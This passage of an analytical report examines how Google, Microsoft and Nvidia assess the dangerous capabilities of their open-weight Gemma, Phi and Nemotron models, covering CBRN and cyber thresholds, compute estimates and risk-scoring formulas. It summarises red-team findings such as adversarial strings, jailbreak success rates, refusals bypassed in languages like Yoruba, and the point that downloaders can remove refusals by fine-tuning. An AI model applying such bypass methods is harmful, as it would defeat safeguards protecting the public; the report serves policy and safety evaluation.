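The argument holds for Gemma 3. Google found the later and stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below the CBRN threshold, and Gemma 3, which answered only 42.4% of the GPQA questions correctly, was probably well below it. Google couldn't have cited the July 2025 finding when it released Gemma 3 in March, but the finding supports the release in hindsight.

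In August 2025, the argument would not have supported releasing an open model nearly as strong as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because the tests of Deep Think gave reason for concern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the company tested Deep Think without the mitigations it later added, and could not yet say whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN. Google released Deep Think anyway, with extra safeguards that included monitoring and limits on abusive accounts, neither of which works for a downloaded model. Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL.

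The standard also changed between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. In August, a model reached the CBRN level if it substantially increased the ability of people with few resources to cause a mass-casualty event. By November, under version 3.0 of the framework, it reached the level if it helped people with low to medium resources in a way that added expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind writes that the new method is better calibrated to real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro beat Deep Think on a benchmark of practical biology tasks and did about as well on virology troubleshooting, yet it stayed below an alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. So the more favorable verdict reflects a change in how Google judges models and can't be explained simply by a weaker model.

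Google may well be right to make that change. In tests of Gemini 3 Pro, experts found that the model mostly saved people time and rarely gave them enough detail to act on. An outside group testing radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. But anyone who infers Gemma's safety from Gemini's also relies on the standard Google chose.

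When Google released Gemma 4, its most recent safety assessment of a frontier model was for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a "safety buffer": if a frontier model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of testing won't reach the critical capability level. For CBRN risks, this reasoning applies well to Gemma 4, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold less than two months before Gemma 4's release.

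It doesn't cover hacking, where Gemini had been above the alert threshold for months. Google had to test Gemini 3.1 Pro further before concluding that it was still below the cyber CCL. Gemini's hacking ability was also improving quickly. Deep Think had solved 4 of 12 hard challenges in a Google benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, though it solved none of a newer, harder set of 13. A future Gemma built from the Gemini 4 generation would raise even more concern about hacking, because Google at first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts.

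The February verdict also doesn't cover the lower Tracked Capability Levels, which Google introduced on 17 April. These levels didn't apply to the Gemma 4 models released on 2 April, but they were in force when Google released the 12-billion-parameter version in June. According to the February card, Gemini 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable information" about CBRN topics, but not enough detail on the critical stages of an attack. It's hard to tell from that description whether the model would reach the tracked level.

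### How much weaker is Gemma?

Gemma also has to be weaker than Gemini in each dangerous area, not just on average. Google's figures for Gemma 2 offer some support for this assumption. Gemma 2 was well behind Gemini 1.5 Pro on hacking and slightly behind on self-proliferation. On five tests of spotting flaws in code, the two models were within a few points of each other, and Gemma 2 did slightly better on two of them. But Gemma 2 beat Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier large model, on the easier hacking challenges and on the steps towards self-proliferation. An open model can therefore overtake an older flagship on some tests within a generation, so it should be compared with a recent one.

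Gemma 4 may have caught up with the Gemini of a year earlier. Google's own figures allow a rough comparison:

| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 19.5% | 21.6% | 34.8% | 20.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming puzzles) | 80.0% | 74.2% | 87.6% | 72.0% |

On these two tests, the largest Gemma 4 was about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model to reach Google's cyber alert threshold. It was also close to o3, the closed model OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with. The test conditions may differ, and programming puzzles don't test hacking directly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, Google responded by adding safeguards and testing Gemini more often, but it has published no hacking test for Gemma 4.

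The same comparison partly supports Google. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the CCL for CBRN or cybersecurity. If Gemma 4 is about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was probably below both CCLs at release. But it may have been close enough to the cybersecurity CCL that Google's rules would call for a closer look if it were a frontier model.

An attacker could also narrow the gap by changing the model. Google acknowledges in its framework that others may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its tests should be conservative.

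Google publishes each Gemma 4 model in two forms, pre-trained and instruction-tuned. The pre-trained model has learned from a huge collection of text and other data but hasn't been through the later training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. Someone who wants a Gemma without refusals may not need to remove them, because they can download the pre-trained model and teach it to follow instructions. Google's filtering of the training data applies to both forms, but its content-safety results are little evidence of what the pre-trained model would produce.

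How much an attacker could add to Gemma 4's capabilities is uncertain. OpenAI found that most of the gain in its biology tests of gpt-oss came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, and little from extra biology training. If that also holds for Gemma 4, and if the Gemini tests got around refusals, the Gemini results already include most of what an attacker could achieve and would be a fairly safe basis for judging Gemma 4. Google hasn't reported running OpenAI's experiment on any Gemma model.

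### Small models and stronger rivals

Gemma's small size is one of the better reasons not to worry much about it. A model with 31 billion parameters can store fewer facts than one with a trillion, and rare technical details are probably among the first facts left out. Thinking mode helps a model reason from what it knows but can't supply facts it never learned, whereas a web search can. Gemma 4 31B scored 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without search and 26.5% with it. An attacker could also connect the model to a search engine, although the search provider would then see the queries.

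Smaller models are also easier to use without anyone noticing. In compressed form, Gemma 4 31B needs about 19 gigabytes of memory, which some consumer graphics cards have. The open model GLM 5.1 has 744 billion parameters and would need roughly 460 gigabytes at the same compression. A well-funded group can rent that much memory, so the difference matters mostly for individuals and people who want to avoid leaving records with a hosting company.

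Google could also reply that stronger open models already exist. It made this argument for the first three generations of Gemma, each time predicting a "negligible effect", but left it out of the safety section for Gemma 4, even though there was plenty of evidence for it by then. On Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, six open-weight models ranked above Gemma 4 31B in June 2026, all with at least 744 billion parameters.

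The Arena ranking reflects which answers people prefer, though, and Google hasn't measured whether higher-ranked models are also better at biology or hacking. On the day Google released Gemma 3, Farabet and Warkentin advertised that it outperformed the much larger Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 in early Arena results. Google argued in the technical report that Gemma 3 would barely affect risk because larger powerful models were already available. Both statements can be true, since DeepSeek R1 still ranked higher, but the ranking gives weaker support to Google's argument about risk because Gemma 3 beat most of its larger rivals.

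Expert interviews and laboratory trials are slow and expensive, which is a reasonable argument against testing every Gemma model as fully as Gemini. That argument is weaker for the multiple-choice CBRN test, which Google already had and had run on two earlier generations. If Google published Gemma 4's score next to Gemini's on the same questions, readers could see directly how much weaker Gemma 4 is.

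### Models for biology and medicine

Google also publishes versions of Gemma that it has trained further for biology and medicine. TxGemma, from 2025, is meant for drug development. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a model released on 1 December 2026 that predicts how cells react to drugs, immune signals and gene edits. Two days later, *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presented Google's most advanced open model for healthcare.

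It is unclear whether Google assessed TxGemma, CellGemma or MedGemma 2 under its framework. DeepMind's frontier-safety page linked to no safety report for TxGemma in July 2026, more than a year after the model's release. CellGemma and MedGemma 2 had been out for only days in early December, and an assessment of them may exist or follow.

Tests of Gemini provide less assurance about these models than about an ordinary Gemma. Google gave each one specialised training, so it could be better than Gemini at a narrow task even though it is much weaker overall. Wallace and colleagues had raised a similar concern about people who train gpt-oss for legitimate science.

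The usual tests may not fit a model like CellGemma, which Google built on a small Gemma 4 model with 4.5 billion effective parameters and trained on more than 564 million cell states. A user enters a treatment and a description of a cell, and the model predicts which genes will become more or less active. It doesn't chat or answer questions, so Google can't give it a multiple-choice test about pathogens or have experts question it. In Google's tests, the correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.15 to 0.76, though the model always beat a simple baseline.

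A model like this probably adds little to the risk of a biological attack, because it gives no instructions and predicts only one step in a long process. A relevant assessment would test what a skilled person could do with the predictions, for example whether they make harmful compounds easier to find. MedGemma 2 is for building clinical tools. If it can answer questions in ordinary language, Google could run its existing CBRN questions on both MedGemma 2 and the Gemma model it is built on. Comparing the scores would show whether the medical training had added dangerous knowledge.

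## Microsoft's governance framework and the Phi models

Microsoft's governance framework very probably doesn't require it to test its Phi models for dangerous abilities. The framework applies to models covered by frontier AI laws, and coverage depends mostly on how much computing was used to train a model. Training Phi-4 took roughly a twelfth of the computing at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Microsoft has published results on how readily Phi models produce harmful content, but these don't measure how much the models could help an attacker.

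Microsoft trains the small Phi models largely on synthetic data, which is text written by other language models, such as exercises with worked solutions.

### From general benchmarks to a risk rating

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is separate from OpenAI's later document of the same name. Microsoft published the first version in February 2025 and the current one a year later. The framework tracks five abilities: helping with CBRN weapons, helping with destructive cyberattacks, acting with advanced autonomy (completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research), undermining human control, and manipulating people at scale. Microsoft hasn't yet set thresholds for the last two.

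Microsoft first screens a model with general benchmarks, a step it calls the leading indicator assessment. It screens any model subject to the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens models it has substantially fine-tuned, meaning the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute used to train the base model.

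The benchmarks cover six abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors of dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft uses only benchmarks that are still hard, typically ones on which the best models score below 70%.

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment. In the framework's first version (2025), Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or better-than-frontier performance in most of them. The current version doesn't define the term.

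Microsoft tests directly for dangerous abilities only in the deeper assessment. Its staff try to draw out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task or connecting it to tools, and they take into account the resources that real attackers would have. For an open model, this could look much like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss after removing its refusals. Microsoft then rates the model on each ability:

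| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't answer, or gives only public information | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates steps of simple attacks, such as phishing, for low-skilled people | Software tasks worth a few hours of work, with human help on complex errors |
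| High | Meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or someone with a science or engineering education with a known one | Meaningfully helps people with low to medium skills carry out highly disruptive attacks | General tasks worth several days of work, or most coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for low-skilled people | Helps low-skilled people exploit major flaws, or well-resourced experts defeat hardened targets | Automates all of AI research at a fraction of the cost |

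Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium risk. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft must use safeguards to bring the rating down to medium, or pause. The executive officers responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft promises to publish the model's risk classification. Internal experts who are independent of the developers decide whether to involve outside testers.

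The low risk level for CBRN is poorly suited to open models. A model qualifies if it doesn't respond to questions about weapons, so one that knows a lot about them but refuses to answer could be rated low. Fine-tuning during the deeper assessment should reveal that knowledge, but a model undergoes that assessment only if the screen flags it.

### What the framework says about open weights

Microsoft has no separate rule for releasing weights. It mentions open-weight models only as a point of comparison. When it rates a model, it considers the extra ability the model gives people "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models".

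This comparison can affect the rating itself. Suppose a new model would meaningfully help an engineer build a known chemical weapon, but a rival's open model already helps just as much. Microsoft could reason that its model adds almost no risk and rate it medium, which would allow a release without further safeguards. As with other marginal arguments, Microsoft could then approve a series of models that each increase the risk slightly.

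The recommendation to the executive officers must also include an argument that "the marginal benefits of a model outweigh any residual risk". This applies to both closed and open models, and Microsoft doesn't say which benefits count. They probably include innovation by others, since Microsoft (2024) told the US government that models with widely available weights can especially drive open innovation. The recommendation must still show a low or medium rating, so the benefits can't replace one.

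For a model rated high, Microsoft requires encrypted weights and strict limits on who can access them. These requirements are as hard to reconcile with a public download as OpenAI's security controls are. Microsoft also repeats the deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk changes materially, and gives the ability to fine-tune the model as an example. Publishing the weights of a closed model that had already been through the deeper assessment should therefore trigger a new one. Phi models are open from the start, so the rule helps only if they had a first assessment.

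### Running Phi through the rules

Training computing can be estimated from a model's size and the amount of text it read:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 8.4 × 10²³.

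The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's act defines frontier models as those above 10²⁶. Phi-4's training took about 1/12 of the first threshold and 1/120 of the second. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk on other grounds, so Phi-4 could still be designated despite falling below the EU threshold.

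| Release | Date of report or release | Framework in force | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | None | Came out before the framework |
| Phi-4-Mini and Phi-4-Multimodal | March 2025 | First version | No screening unless Microsoft expected frontier capabilities |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | First version | No screening unless Microsoft expected frontier capabilities |
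| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | March 2026 | Current version | Outside the framework |
| Aion Instruct | November 2026 | Current version | Outside the framework |

The first version of Microsoft's framework could have applied to a small but unusually strong model. Microsoft screened any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or that it expected to have them. Phi-4-reasoning is the most plausible candidate for the second criterion. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* that it approached the performance of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. But approaching the performance of a strong open model doesn't amount to advancing beyond the frontier, so Microsoft could reasonably have left Phi-4-reasoning out of the screening.

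In 2026, Microsoft replaced these triggers with the laws' own criteria for which models they cover. The framework now covers more large models, because the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of Microsoft's old one. But Microsoft no longer promises to screen small models that its own staff expect to be exceptional. To reach the EU's threshold, a 15-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 110 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as Phi-4.

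The fine-tuning rule wouldn't apply to Phi-4-reasoning either. Microsoft made it by training Phi-4 on answers to 1.4 million prompts. Even at 10,000 tokens per answer, that is 14 billion tokens, or 0.14% of what Phi-4 had already been trained on, and the rule's threshold is a third.

The Phi models therefore appear to fall below the threshold by default, without going through even the first screen. This is an inference from the rules, since neither version of the framework names a Phi model. The closest Microsoft comes is to say that many of its models are "optimized for characteristics such as speed and efficiency, rather than advanced capabilities", and that its broader governance programme covers them.

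Training compute is also a slightly misleading measure for models trained on synthetic data. Phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Phi-4-reasoning on answers generated by o3-mini. The estimate leaves out the compute used to train the OpenAI models, although some of what they had learned passed to the Phi models.

### Tests of willingness

Microsoft's method for making Phi models safe goes back to the previous generation, Phi-3. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle, in which Microsoft's AI Red Team repeatedly attacked release candidates and developers trained the model to fix the weaknesses found. The red team chose its harm categories according to Microsoft's general standard for responsible AI.

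For Phi-4, Microsoft had GPT-4o play a user in simulated conversations and grade the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 7. In the jailbreak test, which included requests for step-by-step illegal advice, 7.3% of Phi-4's samples scored at least 1, compared with 11.1% for the Phi-3 model of the same size and 13% for Llama 3 8B. Phi-4 did worse than Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B when it had to continue a harmful text, with 3.6% of its samples scoring 3 or more, compared with 1.3% for each of the other two.

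The red team then spent two weeks testing Phi-4, posing as both ordinary and hostile users. It found several risky behaviors, which the developers addressed with more safety training. Abdin and colleagues report strong defenses against jailbreaks but say further red teaming is needed to find risks across more scenarios and types of harm.

One of the attacks shows how little this kind of testing reflects what attackers can do with an open model. The red team used an automated method to find strings of characters that made a Phi-3 model comply with harmful requests, and the same strings didn't work on Phi-4. That would be reassuring if Phi-4 were closed, because attackers would have to develop their strings on another model. But anyone who downloads Phi-4 can run the method on it directly, or train it to stop refusing.

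The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes an approach to text safety almost identical to that for Phi-3, with safety training in more languages. Microsoft tested for harmful content and measured how often the models refused harmless requests. For Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft included safety-focused tasks in the training data and reported a modest improvement in recognising toxic language.

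The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes automated red teaming for jailbreaks, copyright problems, and sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content. It reports 1.4% for text safety, presumably the share of answers that broke Microsoft's policies.

These tests measure how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked for one. Like Google's content-safety results for Gemma 4, they don't show what the model could do without its refusals. A model could have a low harm rate because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge to give a harmful answer. Microsoft gives no results on CBRN knowledge, hacking or autonomy in the safety section of the Phi-4 report.

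Microsoft's newest small open model is the 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that it replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser and that anyone can download it under the permissive MIT licence. Microsoft describes it as comparable in quality to Phi-4-mini on everyday web tasks, so it is hard to see how it could raise the risk.

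### Strong reasoning, weak memory

The table gives scores from the Phi-4 report, in percent:

| Test | Phi-4 (14B) | Phi-3 (14B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 31.2 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.4 | 44.6 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 82.6 | 67.8 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 7.6 | 20.9 | 39.4 |

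Phi-4's low SimpleQA score is the best argument for applying lighter safety scrutiny to Phi. Making a weapon depends on many obscure facts, and Phi-4 knows few of them. Abdin and colleagues call its size a fundamental limit on factual knowledge. The score is low partly because Microsoft trained the model to decline when it doesn't know the answer, and an earlier version that guessed more scored higher. But even when it guessed more, the model very rarely got these questions right.

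Abdin and colleagues also found that reasoning training produced smaller improvements in biology and chemistry, where gains would most worry biosecurity experts, than in mathematics and physics. Whatever Phi-4 could add to an attacker's abilities in December 2024, much stronger open models have become available since.

Phi-4 scored 56.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, which was higher than its teacher model's score. The largest Gemma 3 model, released three months later, scored 42.4%, and Google considered that model's progress in science a reason to run a specific CBRN test. The two companies may have run GPQA differently, but a gap of almost 14 points is hard to explain by that alone.

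Poor recall of facts is also the easier problem for an attacker to fix. Microsoft says a search engine would improve Phi-4's factual answers, and OpenAI found that browsing was one of the main sources of improvement in its biology tests of gpt-oss. Besides synthetic data, Phi-4's training data included papers from PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research.

Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by training Phi-4 further, with a tiny fraction of the original computing. This raised Phi-4's scores by more than 50 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks and by more than 25 on programming puzzles. Outsiders could have attempted the same with the public weights. OpenAI saw little gain from extra training on gpt-oss, but gpt-oss, unlike Phi-4, had already had extensive reasoning training. Tests of the original Phi-4 would therefore have been a weaker guide to what the model could do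 after further training than OpenAI's tests were for gpt-oss.

The case for light treatment is even stronger for the Phi models released so far. A model that can't recall basic facts and has trouble following detailed instructions, both weaknesses that Microsoft reports, is unlikely to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. But this argument depends on the models' lack of factual knowledge, which isn't among the six abilities that Microsoft screens for. A short multiple-choice test of CBRN knowledge, run with and without web search, would measure that knowledge directly and cost little for models of this size.

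### The closed MAI models

The Phi models' small size can't fully explain why Microsoft has published so little about dangerous abilities, because its reporting on a much larger closed model has the same gap. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. In June 2026, Microsoft said the model roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks. The paper states that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift are "out of scope for this release".

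The formula used for Phi-4, applied to MAI-Thinking-1's active parameters, gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning. That is 30% below the EU's figure, so whether Microsoft had to screen the model may depend on how much computing the later training added. If the model had reached the deeper assessment, Microsoft would have needed the kind of tests it put out of scope.

Microsoft published far more about how readily the closed model complies with harmful requests than about how readily Phi does. It tested the closed model with about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. The simplest kind succeeded 4.4% of the time and the most adaptive kind 26.8%, similar to rival models. Internal testers also tried more than 2,170 hostile scenarios in 25 policy categories. Microsoft reports that the model balanced safety and helpfulness better than Sonnet 4.6 on CBRN requests. This comparison also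 measures when the model refuses.

Red teamers from outside Microsoft AI's own team found that MAI-thinking-1 reliably refused some requests in English but answered them in Yoruba, Telugu, Burmese and other languages. Microsoft closed much of this gap with more training, which it could do because it controlled the only copies of the model. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, customers had to apply for access to a private preview.

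Google can point to detailed tests of a more capable Google model when it releases Gemma. Microsoft couldn't use the MAI-Thinking-1 report to make the same argument for Phi. It could cite OpenAI's tests of Phi's teacher models, but Phi-4 had outperformed its teacher in science.

A screen based on six general abilities could miss an open model that matches a flagship in one sensitive subject. Cheap specialized models can evidently do this. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the more recent MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical in cybersecurity, on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft presents its model as a tool for defenders, and one benchmark doesn't show that the two models are equally dangerous.

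More outside testing may follow. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft and the UK AI Security Institute have agreed to study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them.

Microsoft has also worked on advice for companies that use open models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents a whitepaper by Microsoft and Nvidia with a shared taxonomy of risks, evaluations and controls. Such advice can help a business protect its systems and customers, but it won't restrain an attacker.

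## Nvidia's risk assessment and the Nemotron models

Nvidia has published a method for scoring the risk of its AI models. Its largest open language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, probably belongs at the highest of the method's five levels, but Nvidia does not appear to have published a score for Ultra or any other Nemotron model. Nvidia releases much of the training data and the training instructions along with the weights, which makes the models easier to check and to modify.

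### No closed flagship to compare with

Nvidia's main business is selling chips for AI, so it gains when other people train and run models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) describes a free chemistry dataset from Nvidia as effectively a loss leader for its hardware. Nvidia therefore has less reason than OpenAI or Google to keep its best model closed.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report released with the model on 4 June, calls Ultra Nvidia's most capable model yet. Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time, and anyone can download it. In October, Briski (2026) presented two more open models, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. On 1 December, Nvidia announced the Nemotron 4 family, which will also be open. Its first model is due in early 2027.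 So there was still no sign of a closed Nvidia flagship in December 2026.

Nvidia presumably has stronger models for particular tasks. To train Ultra, it built more than ten specialised "teacher" models that graded Ultra's attempts in areas such as coding and web search, and it doesn't list them among its released models. Ultra's model card (Nvidia, 2026) also names a "Nemotron 5.5" as the source of some mathematics data. Nvidia hasn't announced a model by that name, so it may be an internal name or a mistake for GPT-5.5, which appears in the same list.

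Google can argue that Gemma is weaker than a Gemini model it has tested thoroughly. Nvidia has no such model, so it has to test Nemotron directly or compare it with other companies' models. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Ultra first among American open-weight models, but behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from China. Nvidia can therefore argue that releasing Ultra adds little marginal risk, though the ranking measures general ability, not skill in biology or hacking.

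OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 wouldn't work for Ultra, because Nvidia couldn't simply assume that Ultra is weaker than o3 in dangerous areas. Ultra scored higher than o3 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools (26.7% to 20.3%) and on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified (71.9% to 69.1%), though the test conditions may differ.

### How a model gets its risk level

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out Nvidia's method, which applies from August 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the document among twelve published frontier safety policies.

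Nvidia starts with a preliminary assessment during the design phase. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the model risk (MR) level. The table gives Nvidia's main examples and what each level requires.

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, translation | Answers requests through an API | Engineers document test results |
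| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Same as MR1 |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document tests and mitigations, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defense and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed risk assessment, approved by the business unit's leader |
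| MR5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed risk assessment, approved by an independent committee |

Ultra can be scored with this table, although two of the three ratings require assumptions. Nvidia's card names no particular industry, so the intended use is MR1. The card describes a general-purpose model for chat, coding, analysis and complex agent work. If this counts as "many undefined capabilities", the capability rating is MR5. Nvidia recommends Ultra for long-running autonomous tasks, so the autonomy rating is MR4 or MR5, depending on whether a person is assumed to supervise it. The highest rating counts, so Ultra comes out at MR5.

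A lenient assessor could treat the same model as a text generator that answers API requests and rate it MR2. Engineers would then only have to document their test results. The stricter reading fits the document better, because Simkin and colleagues reserve the top level for highly capable models that work in an undefined domain. But Nvidia hasn't said which reading it uses.

Nvidia could also argue that Ultra isn't a frontier model. The document describes MR5 as the level for frontier models, states that Nvidia has none in development, and defines them as exceeding "the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Under that definition, even the second-best model in the world isn't frontier. The threshold also rises whenever another company releases a more advanced model, so open models could become steadily more dangerous without ever reaching it.

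Nvidia uses "frontier" more loosely elsewhere. The model card calls Ultra "frontier-scale", and Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents* reports that a coalition of AI companies is helping Nvidia build an "open frontier model" as the basis for Nemotron 4. If that model meets Nvidia's definition of a frontier model, the company will have to apply all of its MR5 measures to it.

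One strength of the method is that Nvidia doesn't lower a model's risk level because of ordinary safeguards. It can move a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing the model under defined conditions and then technically restricting its use to those conditions. But nobody can enforce such a restriction on a downloaded copy, so an open model at MR5 should stay there.

Simkin and colleagues also consider their three criteria a better proxy for risk than training compute. Ultra is evidence for this view. It has 55 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so the formula used for Phi-4 gives about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, not counting the later stages of training. That is two-thirds of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A screen based on that threshold, such as Microsoft's, might miss Ultra, whereas Nvidia's table, on its natural reading, would flag it.

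The committee that approves an MR5 model may not be fully independent. Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example, which is presumably independent of the product team but not of the company.

### How Nvidia scores a hazard

In the detailed assessment, Nvidia identifies the ways a model could cause harm and scores each one. For frontier models it lists four hazards: cyber offence, CBRN threats, persuasion and manipulation, and discrimination at scale. The score is

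$$\text{Risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harm that lasts longer, starts faster, or is harder to detect or predict. Possible scores range from 1 to 64.

The next table applies the formula to two hazards of a model like Ultra. Nvidia has not published such ratings for Ultra, so all ten inputs are assumptions.

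| Factor | Helps someone make a biological weapon | Gives biased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability: 1 | High probability: 4 |
| Duration | Permanent: 2 | Intermittent: 1 |
| Speed of onset | Rapid: 1 | Instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Hard to detect: 1 | Easily detectable: 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random: 2 | Uniform: 1 |
| Score | 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18 |

On these inputs, biased answers score twice as high as help with a biological weapon. Changing the other assumptions about the weapon doesn't fix this if its probability stays very low, because they can raise its score to 16 at most. The formula ignores how many people are harmed. Its severity term covers only how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts, so one death and a million deaths get the same severity score if they happen equally quickly. The frequency scale is also too narrow for rare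 disasters, since a "high" probability counts only four times as much as a "very low" one.

Simkin and colleagues caution that the exact size of a score isn't very informative and that comparing risks with one another is more useful, but in this example the comparison goes wrong.

Nvidia also sets no score above which it must withhold a model. The MR level determines who has to approve a release, and the hazard scores inform that person or committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' policies and found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. It criticises commitments so vague that outsiders can't predict a company's decisions or tell whether it kept its word. That criticism applies well to Nvidia's method, which scores hazards without setting a limit.

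After scoring a hazard, Nvidia recalculates the score to account for safeguards. In its template, the disinformation score falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add an invisible watermark. (The published scale can't produce 49; the nearest possible score is 48.) All three safeguards work outside the model, so when a malicious user runs an open model, the score after safeguards should be close to the original one.

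Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that fewer ways to reduce risk remain once a model can be downloaded. Even so, many of the measures they describe suit a hosted service: checking customers' identities, capping requests, rolling back to an earlier version, and deleting the model as a last resort. They also plan to restrict fine-tuning of frontier models in Nvidia's own customisation software, but an attacker could use other software.

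Nvidia's four hazards don't include loss of human control, although autonomy affects the MR level. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also leaves it out, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases this risk more than a closed release would. That is a good reason to omit it when comparing open and closed releases, but it doesn't justify omitting it from Nvidia's list, which is supposed to cover frontier models in general.

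### What Nvidia published with the models

Nvidia says it stores all relevant data from its risk evaluations in its model cards. Ultra's main card reports about two dozen benchmark results on coding, agent tasks, science, following instructions and long documents. None of these benchmarks measures CBRN knowledge or the ability to attack computer systems, though Nvidia may have run such tests without including them in the main card. The card refers to separate subcards for safety, explainability, bias and privacy, where a risk score would most likely appear.

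A company can publish the risk level it assigns to an open model, so that readers know its conclusion even if they disagree with it. The AI company Reflection did this in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which states that the company's first open-weight model met the "Limited" risk threshold across key categories of systemic harm in its own framework.

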